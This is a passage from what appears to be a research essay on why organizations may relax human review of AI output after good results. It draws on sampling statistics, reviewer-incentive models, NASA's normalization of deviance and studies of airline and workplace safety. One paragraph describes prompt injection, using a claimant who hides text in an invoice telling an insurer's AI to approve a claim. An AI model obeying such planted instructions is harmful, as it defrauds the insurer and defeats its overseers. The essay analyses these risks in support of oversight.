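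A milder version of this pattern could easily happen at the insurer, although critics have said that only an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outwit the inspector could produce the full version. Managers who are pleased with 100 clean drafts may start giving the system harder claims. If its error rate is 1 percent under full review and 5 percent under sampling, nine wrong letters still go out for each one the sample catches, but this happens every 373 drafts instead of every 1,173. About 2.4 percent of letters are then wrong, more than twice the limit the manager was counting on.

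Mistakes by AI systems may also come in groups. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that their errors might be more correlated than people's. Suppose the 250 clean drafts use only five letter templates, and the system gets each template either always right or always wrong. The manager then has only five independent trials instead of 250. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45 percent.

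Finally, a draft counts as clean if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with it, even if it contains mistakes. In *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, Illingworth (2026) reports on a study of 416 people by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. When the AI was wrong, people working alone caught 36.7 percent of the mistakes, and people with an AI assistant caught 20.6 percent. If the insurer's handlers did only that well, finding no mistakes in 250 drafts would rule out only error rates above roughly 3 percent for unaided handlers and 6 percent for those with an assistant. Handlers who know the policy wording may do much better, but the insurer won't know unless it tests them.

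### When careful reading does not pay

The manager may keep full review and still lose much of its benefit, because the handlers decide how carefully they read. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the *human-AI contracting paradox* in 2025. The more accurate an AI system becomes, the more an employer must pay people to check it properly.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, derive the result in a more general form. An AI system makes a mistake with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and catches a mistake with probability q(e). The employer cannot see the effort, so it pays an amount R for each correct output. A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the gain in the chance of catching a mistake. The reviewer therefore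 adds effort until

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

where c′(e) is the cost of that extra effort. To keep the effort the same as p falls, the employer must raise R in proportion to 1/p.

Suppose that reading a draft carefully takes a handler $2 worth of effort and reveals any mistake. If 2 percent of drafts are wrong, reading raises the chance of a correct letter by two percentage points, so the bonus for a correct letter must be at least $100 to make reading worthwhile. If a new version cuts the error rate to 0.2 percent, the bonus must be at least $1,000. The insurer would pay it on nearly every letter, including the 998 in 1,000 that were correct before anyone read them.

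Reading drafts might still be worth the effort. If a wrong letter does $2,000 of harm, reading a draft takes $2 of effort and prevents $4 of expected harm, even at the lower error rate. A manager who could order careful reading would do so, but one who had to pay $1,000 a letter for it would not.

The result depends on pay never falling below zero. If the insurer could fine a handler $1,000 for each wrong letter, the threat would make reading worthwhile without a large bonus. Few people would accept such a contract, but many worry about their reputation or losing their job, which works a little like a fine. So the result is better read as describing a pressure on attention than as a forecast of wages.

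More elaborate bonuses reduce the problem but do not remove it. Yin and colleagues prove that pay that depends only on accuracy must still grow without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. That minimum rises by about 60 percent when errors fall from 2 to 0.2 percent. Checking a random sample of the handlers' letters does not solve the problem either, because a handler who reads nothing will nearly always pass.

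According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, firms facing this problem may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. They may also keep paying for supervision that has quietly stopped.

Reviewers' effort can also drop suddenly. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a person who puts in full effort while the AI is unreliable and cuts back abruptly once its reliability passes a threshold. The person weighs what more effort would achieve against the burden of making it, and the model includes no aspiration levels.

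There is some evidence that people respond this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Someone who only wanted to save effort would have accepted the predictions, so incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

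Pay also cannot restore a skill that reviewers have lost. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI weakens the abilities that good oversight requires. A handler who has not written a claim letter for two years may read every draft carefully and still miss errors.

The company itself can have too little reason to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that using unverified AI can be rational for a firm when others bear part of the harm. Suppose a wrong letter does $200 of harm, of which the insurer pays only $50 and its customers bear the rest. Reading a draft then pays for itself only when more than 4 percent of drafts are wrong, compared with 1 percent if the insurer paid for all the harm. The insurer would check much less than the total risk justifies, as the satisficing hypothesis predicts,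 but it would be weighing its own costs correctly.

### Paying for attention in other ways

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI system give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct it. If the insurer plants a mistake in one draft in twenty and pays $40 for each one a handler catches, reading a draft is worth $2 on average to the handler, whether the system's own error rate is 2 percent or 0.2 percent.

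Planting mistakes also lets an organization measure how many mistakes reviewers miss, which it cannot learn by counting clean drafts. But the planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the planted kind. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data with simulated reviewers who respond to pay as the model assumes. The method cut the cost of reaching a given statistical precision by roughly 70 to 80 percent, but the simulations do not show how actual employees would behave.

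Other remedies reduce the attention that checking requires. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster and easier. He also stresses the skill of knowing which tasks to leave to the AI, as when a radiologist knows which conditions it reads well. His fellow panelist Alex Moehring suggests fully automating cases where the AI is confident and sending people the harder ones. This would reduce checking overall, but it works only if the AI's confidence reliably predicts its accuracy.

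### How departures become normal

An organization can also stop taking precautions without anyone calculating that they are unnecessary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. In 1977, tests showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, which the designers had not intended. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings. They studied the damage, concluded that the ring could lose more material and still seal, and noted that there was a second ring behind it. When some later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

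Vaughan describes a repeating sequence. A sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge the added risk, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies again. Each safe return made the latest level of damage seem more normal. Challenger then took off in unusually cold weather, and a joint failed.

Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers largely followed the agency's procedures, although people often use her term *normalization of deviance* to mean ignoring the rules. They wrote the analyses and held the reviews, but what they regarded as acceptable moved a long way from the original design. An insurer could likewise document every decision to review fewer drafts and still end up with far too little review.

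The process differs from the updating rule for aspiration levels, under which good results raise the standard for future results, because safe flights at NASA lowered the standard for a precaution. Those flights were also weak evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12 percent on the risk per flight, assuming that every flight faced the same conditions.

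At the insurer, such a change could be hard to see from month to month. If handlers each month read a tenth less than they did the month before, after seven months they are reading less than half of the drafts. A manager will notice the decline by comparing each month with the original rule rather than with the previous month.

The original rule may have been too strict. An organization that never relaxed a precaution would learn nothing from experience, and reading every draft may be wasteful once a system has a long and well-tested record. The danger comes from treating the absence of harm as a measurement of risk. If managers give each exception an end date and check it against the original standard, the organization can learn without letting one exception become the starting point for the next.

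Security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in December 2025 that AI vendors are repeating the pattern, in an essay quoted at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). He says vendors have come to trust the output of AI models, although the models do not follow instructions consistently. Companies let these outputs trigger important actions, and over time they become less careful or skip human oversight because "it worked last time." Rehberger adds that models are even less dependable under attack, for example through *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A claimant could hide text in a repair invoice telling the insurer's system to approve the claim.

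This argument is especially strong for deliberate attacks, because attackers choose when to act. A criminal who learns that the insurer has stopped reading invoices has a good reason to attack then. The "evil demon" that seemed unrealistic in a factory is a fair description of such a person. A year without attacks under full review is therefore weak evidence about how many attacks to expect once review ends.

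However, the essay is limited evidence of what vendors have done. It relies on an analogy with NASA, and the passages Willison quotes contain no figures for how much human review took place at companies before and after a period of success. A vendor that removes an approval step may have become used to the risk, but it may also want a faster product or expect its customers to bear the losses.

### Telling the explanations apart

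To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to observe when checking falls and what reverses it, not just that it falls after good results.

| Observation | Satisficing | Justified sampling | Weak incentives | Normalization of deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results cross the aspiration level | Sudden drop in checking | No drop unless costs or the sampling plan call for one there | No drop in effort unless pay makes one worthwhile there | Gradual decline with no break |
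| Peers using the same AI get worse results | Less checking | More checking | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Mistakes become more costly | Little change while results are satisfactory | More checking | Little change unless pay changes | Little change until harm occurs |
| Reviewers earn more for catching mistakes | Little change in the share assigned for review | Little change in the share assigned for review | More careful reading | Little change in accepted practice |
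| A near miss occurs | More checking if managers count it as a failure | More checking | Brief rise in effort | Less caution if people take it as proof of safety |

Managers' responses to peers' results may be the best way to distinguish satisficing from weighing risk. Suppose two insurers use the same AI system, and a manager at one learns that the other's error rate has risen. If she is satisficing and has a social aspiration, her own results now look better by comparison and she can relax oversight. A manager who weighs risk should worry that the same fault will appear in her own drafts, and check more. The test works less well if the insurers use different systems, because the other's errors then provide little evidence about her own.

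Insurers whose AI systems are equally accurate can also be on opposite sides of their aspiration levels because their past results differ. Satisficing predicts that an insurer with 98 percent accuracy will relax oversight if it is used to 96 percent, but not if it is used to 99 percent. However, a manager who weighs risk may also react to a decline from 99 to 98 percent, because it could be the start of a larger one. The comparison is more convincing once both systems have been stable for some time and older results no longer help predict errors.

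The cost of mistakes is easier to study within one company. If the system is equally accurate on small and large claims, a manager who weighs costs will have handlers review a larger share of the large ones. Equal review of both would count against justified sampling, but it would not by itself prove satisficing, since the company might find one rule easier to run.

A bonus can make people read more closely whatever caused their attention to slip, so an improvement after a bonus doesn't show that incentives caused the decline. A better test would hold the bonus and the share of planted mistakes constant while the AI system improves. If incentives explain the decline, reviewers should keep catching planted mistakes at the same rate. If they catch fewer, fatigue or loss of skill may be responsible. Higher hourly wages, by contrast, make review more expensive and give a cost-conscious manager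 a reason to order less of it.

Near misses can help a researcher distinguish between the explanations only if the researcher knows how people interpreted them. Suppose the system approves a $90,000 payment to the wrong person, and the bank happens to reject it because of a typing error in the account number. Under Dodge's plan, this counts as a defect and full review resumes. A manager who looks only at money lost sees another month without an incident, and one who believes the bank's checks prevented the loss may decide that the handlers are not needed. NASA's later swings between caution and confidence suggest that the same organization can respond differently at different times.

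## Company records: performance targets and accident rates

Few companies record how closely their managers check work, but many have to report their profits and their accidents. Researchers have used these records to study whether a company becomes less safe when its results reach the level its managers regard as good enough. Most of the studies use a profit target as that level, so they mainly show how financial success or failure affects safety. The equivalent at the insurer would be to study how its profits, rather than its AI system's accuracy, affect how many drafts the handlers read.

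### Are profitable airlines safer?

Researchers use airlines for this kind of study because American carriers must disclose their finances and the National Transportation Safety Board records their accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident records of 35 US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins, roughly the share of revenue left after operating costs. The study used each airline's margin from the year before because accidents cost money, so profits from the same year would have made it hard to tell cause from effect.

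An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from about 15 percent fewer accidents to slightly more. But the link was stronger, and the estimate more precise, when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the period. This makes it harder to explain the link by saying that some airlines have good managers who both make money and prevent accidents.

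The link was strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at large ones. Rose also studied *incidents*, hazardous events that don't cause death, serious injury or major damage. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported slightly more incidents when they were more profitable. Airlines have some choice over what they report as an incident, and Rose points out that the more safety-conscious ones may report more.

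Rose's explanations don't involve aspiration levels. An airline that is short of money may be unable to pay for maintenance and training, and one close to bankruptcy may not expect to bear the full cost of a crash. Passengers can't see how much an airline spends on safety, so the airline can cut that spending without losing many customers right away.

Later work supports the idea that money problems affect safety through management. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) found that accidents and incidents across the US airline industry increased with fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility. Stamolampros then compared two possible explanations, managers' decisions (represented by health and safety violations) and staff stress (represented by employees' online reviews). The violations explained the pattern better. They are also a more direct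 measure of oversight than crashes are, although a violation can have many causes besides a lack of checking.

### A peak at the profit target

Rose had no measure of the profit each airline regarded as a success, and the statistical model could only show accidents rising steadily or falling steadily with profit. *Perils and profits* (Madsen, 2013) removed both limits. Madsen based the study on Cyert and March's theory of the firm, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). The study compared the profitability of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 with a historical aspiration, meaning a goal based on each airline's own recent performance.

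The airlines had 915 accidents in those years, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profitability was close to its goal. The risk fell by about 7 percent for each 10 percent by which the airline missed or exceeded the goal, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents and found the same pattern.

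This is a problem for the simple claim that managers pay less attention to safety the further their firm exceeds its target. Suppose three airlines each aim for a profit of $100 million and earn $70 million, $100 million and $130 million. If the claim were right, the airline earning $130 million should be the most dangerous. Rose's results point instead to the one earning $70 million, and Madsen's to the one earning $100 million. If the 10 percent is a share of the goal and the effect compounds, the other two have about 20 percent less risk than the airline that earned $100 million.

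Madsen's result also does not fit a sudden drop in scrutiny at the aspiration level. If risk falls equally on both sides of that level, an airline just below its goal is about as dangerous as one just above it. Under the oversight hypothesis, the airline just above should be more dangerous because it checks less.

Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realizing it. This fits March and Shapira's idea that a manager's attention shifts between the aspiration level and survival. A small saving matters most when it can turn a miss into a success. If the insurer's handlers read 9,000 drafts a quarter and each reading costs $2, the firm could save $18,000 a quarter by not reading them. That would cover a profit shortfall of $15,000, but it would hardly help a firm $2 million short, and a firm $2 million ahead would not need it.

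A peak may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether profitable airlines are safer. A straight line fitted to data with a peak slopes upward if most airlines are below their goals and downward if most are above them. Rose's finding could therefore reflect one side of Madsen's peak, though the two studies cover mostly different years and only Madsen's measured distance from a goal.

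Airlines far from their usual profits may also differ in other ways. A carrier in crisis might ground its oldest planes, and a booming one might buy new planes, so both could become safer without anyone paying more attention to safety. The cost of accidents is a less likely explanation, because it would push airlines with many accidents well below their profit goals, where Madsen found less risk.

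### Cutting costs to reach a forecast

Publicly traded companies are also under pressure to meet analysts' earnings forecasts. When eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, its share price fell 22 percent. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) asked whether employees get hurt more often when firms are trying to avoid such a miss.

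The two researchers used US Occupational Safety and Health Administration records of injuries serious enough to need medical treatment or time off work. The sample contained 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), a repost of the researchers' article. Firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts had injury rates 5 to 15 percent higher, depending on the comparison. OHS Insider, a trade publication, puts the difference at about one injured worker in 24, compared with one in 27.

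Firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts had higher injury rates than firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Here too the danger was greatest near the target, but among firms that had reached it. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes two likely causes. Among the firms that met or just beat forecasts, injuries were higher where the firm had cut discretionary spending, which would fit cuts to oversight and training. They were also higher where employees produced more, which would fit faster work and longer hours. Discretionary spending covers much more than safety, so the study does not show how much firms cut supervision.

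This finding complicates the earlier test of the oversight hypothesis, which compares checking just below and just above the aspiration level. The test assumes that a firm relaxes after reaching its target, but the firms in this study may have cut safety spending *in order to* reach it. Suppose the insurer needs to bring its cost per claim below $40 and gets from $40.50 to $39.80 by having handlers read fewer drafts. A researcher would see full review above $40 and reduced review below it, and could easily conclude that success had made the managers complacent. Monthly records would show whether the cut came before or after the firm met its target.

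The link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance premiums more, and at firms with a lot of government business, which they can lose over a poor safety record. In each case, injuries were harder for managers to ignore. An insurer could make wrong letters harder to ignore by charging the cost of each one to the department that sent it.

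Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms followed by more analysts, especially firms with weak internal governance. Analysts' forecasts put pressure on managers, but analysts also monitor them, and managers discussed safety more on earnings calls when more analysts took part. To keep the benefit of outside attention without the pressure, a firm could have outsiders ask how much checking it does as well as what it earns.

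### The reverse pattern in British factories

A study of British manufacturers found nearly the reverse of the peak seen in airlines, which Madsen had expected other industries to show too. Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, reported that firms were more likely to break safety or environmental law the further their profits were above or below their aspiration level.

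The study matched 187 cases in which a privately held manufacturer broke the law between 2008 and 2012 with 187 firms of similar size and industry that did not. A firm's historical aspiration was its average return on assets over two earlier years, and its social aspiration was its industry's average return. A firm that earned 6, 8 and 10 percent in successive years would be three points above its historical aspiration in the third year. If its industry averaged 12 percent that year, it would be two points below its social aspiration. The researchers looked at whether the firm broke the law the following year.

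Firms were more likely to break the law the further their performance was above or below either aspiration level, and the effect was strongest for firms doing better than their industry. Wiengarten and colleagues report raw model coefficients rather than changes in probability, so their results show the direction of the effect better than its size. Lawbreaking was rare at any level of profit, and about 2.5 percent of the firms in their data broke the law in a given year.

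The simple comparisons show very little of this pattern. Among the lawbreaking firms, 65 were above both aspiration levels and 55 were below both, compared with 65 and 48 among the matched firms. The correlations between breaking the law and the four distances were all between −0.09 and 0.01. The effect appears only after the model adjusts for size, wages and other factors, one of which is partly calculated from profitability. This makes the result less convincing than Madsen's, even though its aspiration levels are easier to reproduce.

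The outcome in this study also differs from an airline accident, which can result from bad luck or a brief lapse. A British firm counts as having broken safety law only after a conviction, and these convictions usually concern more serious or lasting failures. Companies reported about 70,000 workplace accidents to the regulator in 2017–18, and only 493 firms were found guilty. Prosecutors concentrate on extreme cases, such as deaths and repeated violations, so the records depend partly on which firms the regulator investigated.

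Wiengarten and colleagues considered two reasons why successful firms might break rules. Managers might fear that they cannot sustain their results, or they might be overconfident and believe they can get away with things that others cannot. If fear were the reason, firms with spare capacity, labor or inventory should break fewer rules, because they have other ways to improve their results. In five of six tests, the researchers did not find this pattern among firms above their aspiration levels, so they favor overconfidence. But they did not measure what managers believed, and the lack of an effect from spare resources is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

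Evidence from larger companies offers some support. Kellogg Institute's *Why “Good” Firms do Bad Things* describes a 2010 study by Yuri Mishina and colleagues, which examined manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Firms were more likely to act illegally when they performed above their own aspirations or above outsiders' expectations. This finding is closer to the claim that success makes firms careless, but an illegal act may be a deliberate attempt to gain something rather than a lapse in checking.

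### Replacing aircraft after a crash

Accident rates depend on luck, weather and pilots' skill as well as managers' decisions. *Safe or Profitable?* (Gaba and Greve, 2019) instead studies a decision that managers control, whether to sell aircraft after a serious accident. Replacing aircraft that seem less safe is expensive because airlines often sell them at a discount and pay a premium for new ones, so one might expect profitable airlines to do it more.

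The researchers combined accident records from airlines around the world with data on the aircraft each airline owned. They counted accidents that left a plane permanently unfit to fly. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29 percent. Among airlines with worse safety records, those with low profits were 50 percent more likely to sell aircraft than those with high profits.

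Gaba and Greve explain this by the need to survive. An airline that misses both its safety goal and its profit goal cannot easily pursue both, since safer planes cost money. Missing both also makes its managers worry that the company will fail, so they prioritize the goal that seems more important for survival. For an airline that is safety, because another crash could put an already weak company out of business. A profitable airline is more likely to survive a scandal, so its managers feel less pressure to act. Less profitable airlines were also more willing to sell their aircraft when press coverage of those aircraft was at its worst.

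Weak airlines might also sell planes simply because they need cash. Comparing a group's sales after an accident with its usual sales partly addresses this, since some airlines may always sell a lot. But it doesn't rule out that the accident itself left the weak airlines short of cash.

Rose found more accidents among struggling airlines, even though these airlines seem to respond more strongly to accidents. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that different people are responsible for the accidents and the response. Senior managers decide which aircraft to buy and sell, and they know what a crash could do to the company. Cost-cutting elsewhere in the airline may make flights less safe, and senior managers may replace aircraft partly to compensate.

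The same division could arise with AI. After a public failure, an insurer's board might replace its AI supplier while a claims manager with a shrinking budget has handlers read fewer of the new system's drafts. A researcher who looked only at the board's decision would conclude that the insurer had become more careful. But replacing the system does not ensure that anyone checks the new one, which has no record at the insurer to justify reading fewer drafts.

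### Learning from accidents

In research on American freight railroads, the aspiration level is an accident rate. This makes it better evidence of what happens when an organization is satisfied with its safety than research on profit targets, which offers little. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) examines the accident costs of the largest freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. It treats a railroad as learning if its accident costs fell as it, or other railroads, gained experience of running trains and having accidents.

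A railroad learned more from its own experience when its accident rate was close to its aspiration level. When the rate was further from that level, the railroad learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. Baum and Dahlin conclude that organizations near their aspiration level refine what they already do, while those further away look elsewhere for ideas. This fits Cyert and March's account of search.

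Accident rates tend to return toward normal after an unusually bad year, which can look like learning. But this tendency alone would not explain why a railroad's own experience became less useful while other railroads' experience became more useful.

Organizations close to their aspiration level continued to learn, which is encouraging for oversight. But a derailment is hard to miss even if nobody was inspecting the track, while the insurer's experience of its AI system consists largely of mistakes that its handlers find, so it shrinks when they read fewer drafts. If the insurer resembles the railroads, it will depend most on its own experience when accuracy is near the aspiration level. Satisfied managers might reduce review at the same point and cut off that experience.

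Learning from others may also be harder with AI than with trains. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* identifies several ways railroads learn from failures. They can analyze their own accidents, copy other railroads' responses, adopt the recommendations of outside agencies that investigate accidents, or change because regulators act on patterns across the industry. An insurer can learn about another insurer's AI failures in these ways only if someone investigates those failures and publishes the results.

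Kim and Rhee (2017), in *How airlines learn from airline accidents*, used the safety board's records of accidents and incidents at US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2014. They counted a later fall in an airline's accident rate as learning. Airlines improved more when a larger share of their accidents had causes within the airline, and this effect was stronger at airlines performing below their aspiration level.

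This result can be reconciled with the railroad study, in which organizations further from their aspiration level learned less from their own experience. Kim and Rhee measured the share of accidents that had internal causes, whereas Baum and Dahlin measured a railroad's total experience. An airline, for example, may learn little from another hundred ordinary flights but a lot from one crash that its own mechanics caused.

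Kim and Rhee's result also seems to conflict with Audia and Brion's finding that managers play down bad results. Official accident records may explain the difference, because it is harder for an airline to blame the weather when a federal investigator has blamed its maintenance. If an insurer's own AI team decides whether a wrong letter was the system's fault or the customer's, the team can more easily protect its reputation, and the insurer may learn less.

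### What the records say about checking AI

The studies use different aspiration levels and different outcomes, which explains some of the disagreement between them.

| Study | What the researchers compared performance with | Outcome | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | No aspiration level; used the previous year's profit margin | Accidents and incidents | Fewer at higher profits, mainly among smaller airlines |
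| Madsen | The airline's recent profitability | Accidents and incidents | Most when profitability is near the goal |
| Caskey and Ozel | Analysts' earnings forecasts | Workplace injuries | Most when earnings meet or just beat the forecast |
| Wiengarten and colleagues | The firm's past profits and its industry's profits | Convictions for breaking safety or environmental law | More when profits are further away in either direction |
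| Gaba and Greve | Profit and safety goals | Aircraft sales after a serious accident | Larger response at low-profit airlines |
| Baum and Dahlin | The railroad's accident-rate aspiration | Accident costs | More learning from own experience near the aspiration level |
| Kim and Rhee | The airline's aspiration level | Later accident rate | More learning from internal causes below the aspiration level |

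The simplest version of the oversight hypothesis predicts that safety drops suddenly at the aspiration level and stays lower as results improve. None of these studies found that pattern. Caskey and Ozel come closest, but injuries were lower again at firms that beat the forecast comfortably. The studies of British factories and S&P 500 manufacturers do suggest that success can encourage rule-breaking. Together, Madsen's results and those of Caskey and Ozel are better evidence for a different danger, that people take risks with safety when a small saving would be enough to reach a financial target.

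That danger could well apply to AI, because reviewers' hours are easy to cut. We can infer much less from this evidence about whether managers check an AI system less once they are satisfied with its accuracy. To study that, a researcher would need an aspiration level for accuracy, and profit is not a substitute.

These studies also seldom observe oversight itself. A profit target might affect how much checking people do, and less checking might lead to more accidents, but most of the records contain only the target and the accidents. Injuries could instead rise because employees are working longer hours, even if the number of inspections stays the same. People who review an AI system's work also get tired, and a reviewer who has to read twice as many drafts in a day may miss more mistakes even though the firm still reports that every draft was reviewed.

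Accident records are also likely to be more complete than records of AI mistakes. An airline cannot easily hide a wrecked plane, but a wrong letter may go unnoticed unless a handler reads it or a customer complains. If a researcher repeated Madsen's study with the mistakes that insurers recorded, the insurers that had cut their checking most might look the safest. To avoid this, the researcher would need people to independently check a random sample of letters, with the same care at every firm.

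Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 2 percent of the insurer's letters are wrong, and pressure to meet a target raises that rate by 12 percent, similar to the rise in injuries that Caskey and Ozel found. The insurer would then send 22.4 wrong letters per thousand instead of 20. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would have to check about 56,000 letters from before the change and 56,000 from after it. The share of drafts that handlers read is much easier to measure, and a drop from reading every draft to reading one in ten would be obvious within a day.

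Timing could help separate financial pressure from satisfaction with the AI system. If handlers read fewer drafts in the last weeks of a quarter when the insurer is just short of its profit target, and go back to normal when the next quarter starts, the target is the likely cause. If reading falls after several months of good accuracy and stays low regardless of profits, satisfaction with the system is a better explanation, although managers may also have good evidence that less reading is safe.

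## Company records: what serious failures and near misses change

Suppose the insurer's AI system wrongly refuses 40 claims after a storm, and a newspaper finds out. The managers might raise the required accuracy from 98 to 99 percent. They might keep the old standard but tell the handlers that accuracy now comes before speed. Or they might leave both the standard and the priorities as they were, and have everyone read every draft until the public attention fades.

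People could reasonably call any of these a reset. For a few weeks they would look the same, because the handlers read more drafts in every case, but they differ in how long they last. A new numerical standard, under which 98.5 percent is a failure, lasts until somebody changes it back. A new order of priority among goals lasts until another goal becomes more pressing, which could happen within a month if a long queue of unpaid claims builds up. A temporary rise in attention ends without anyone deciding to end it.

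Researchers have followed space programs, drug makers and airlines for years after something went wrong. They have found good evidence that priorities shift and attention fades, but almost no evidence that these organizations set new numerical standards.

### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

After Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA flew no shuttles for more than two and a half years. In the 1990s the agency adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper" and cut the shuttle program's budget and staff. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven, and NASA grounded the shuttles again. Investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business.

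Insulating foam had come off during Columbia's launch and hit the wing. The year before, foam had come off during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of the boosters. Atlantis completed its mission, and NASA did not treat the flight as a near miss and did little to follow up. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), the management researcher Vinit Desai explains the difference by saying that Atlantis counted as a success and Columbia as a failure. The hazard was much the same on both flights, but where the foam landed was largely luck.

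By then, NASA had flown 87 missions in a row without losing a crew. But the shuttle lost two of its first 113 flights, and even at that rate, a run that long has about a one-in-five chance of happening.

NASA's priorities seem to have shifted, with safety coming before cost and schedule after each disaster and cost gaining importance again in between. But one agency with two disasters cannot show how organizations usually behave, and patterns are easy to find when the outcome is already known.

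### Drug makers after a serious error

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler used qualitative evidence from the two shuttle accidents to build a general theory, which they then tested on drug makers. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), they argue that a serious error shifts an organization's attention toward safety and away from goals such as efficiency and innovation. As this effect weakens over time, other activities regain attention, and some of them lead to the next serious error.

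The test covered every company that introduced a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1997 and 2004. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. A serious error could be the withdrawal of a drug for safety reasons, the FDA's refusal to approve a new drug, or a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind of warning on a drug's label.

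The researchers measured each company's focus on safety by its drug testing and its scientific articles connected to new clinical trials, and its focus on innovation by its patent applications. After a serious error, companies did more testing and published more of these articles, and they applied for significantly fewer patents. Both changes later faded, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, which does not say how quickly.

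Because testing rose while patent applications fell, the companies seem to have changed their priorities rather than increased activity in every department. The effect faded, which suggests that the change was temporary. The study doesn't show that companies set a new numerical standard for acceptable harm, because the researchers measured only what companies did.

Changes in these measures may have other explanations. A company that still wants to sell a drug the FDA has refused may have to run more trials, which end once the FDA's questions are answered. Some of the rise and fall in testing could therefore reflect the regulator's demands rather than the company's memory. Articles about trials also help a company repair its reputation, and a company that has just lost a profitable drug may have less money for research.

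Forgetting is also hard to distinguish from satisficing here. Under Cyert and March's theory, search stops when performance recovers, whereas Haunschild and her colleagues expect attention to fade as time passes after the error. Serious drug errors are so rare that a company's record usually looks normal again the following year, so both theories predict a decline. Accuracy figures for an AI system arrive much more often and could separate the two. The insurer's handlers would seem to be satisficing if they returned to sampling when accuracy passed 98 percent, and forgetting if they drifted back to it after a year regardless of accuracy.

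UT Austin News lists staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without serious errors as reasons companies forget. Polidoro also said that nothing in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at two competing goals. That is discouraging for an insurer that wants its letters to be both fast and accurate, though hiring more reviewers would ease the conflict.

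### Modeling the cycle

Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, turned this account into a computer simulation in 2024. Attention to safety, A, changes each month by

E(A* − A)/g − A/d

apart from a scaling constant. E is 1 if a serious error happens that month and 0 otherwise. A* is the level of attention managers want after an error, g is the time attention takes to build, and d is the time it takes to erode. When there are no errors only the last term matters, and attention shrinks by the same proportion every month:

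A(t) = A(0) × e^(−t/d)

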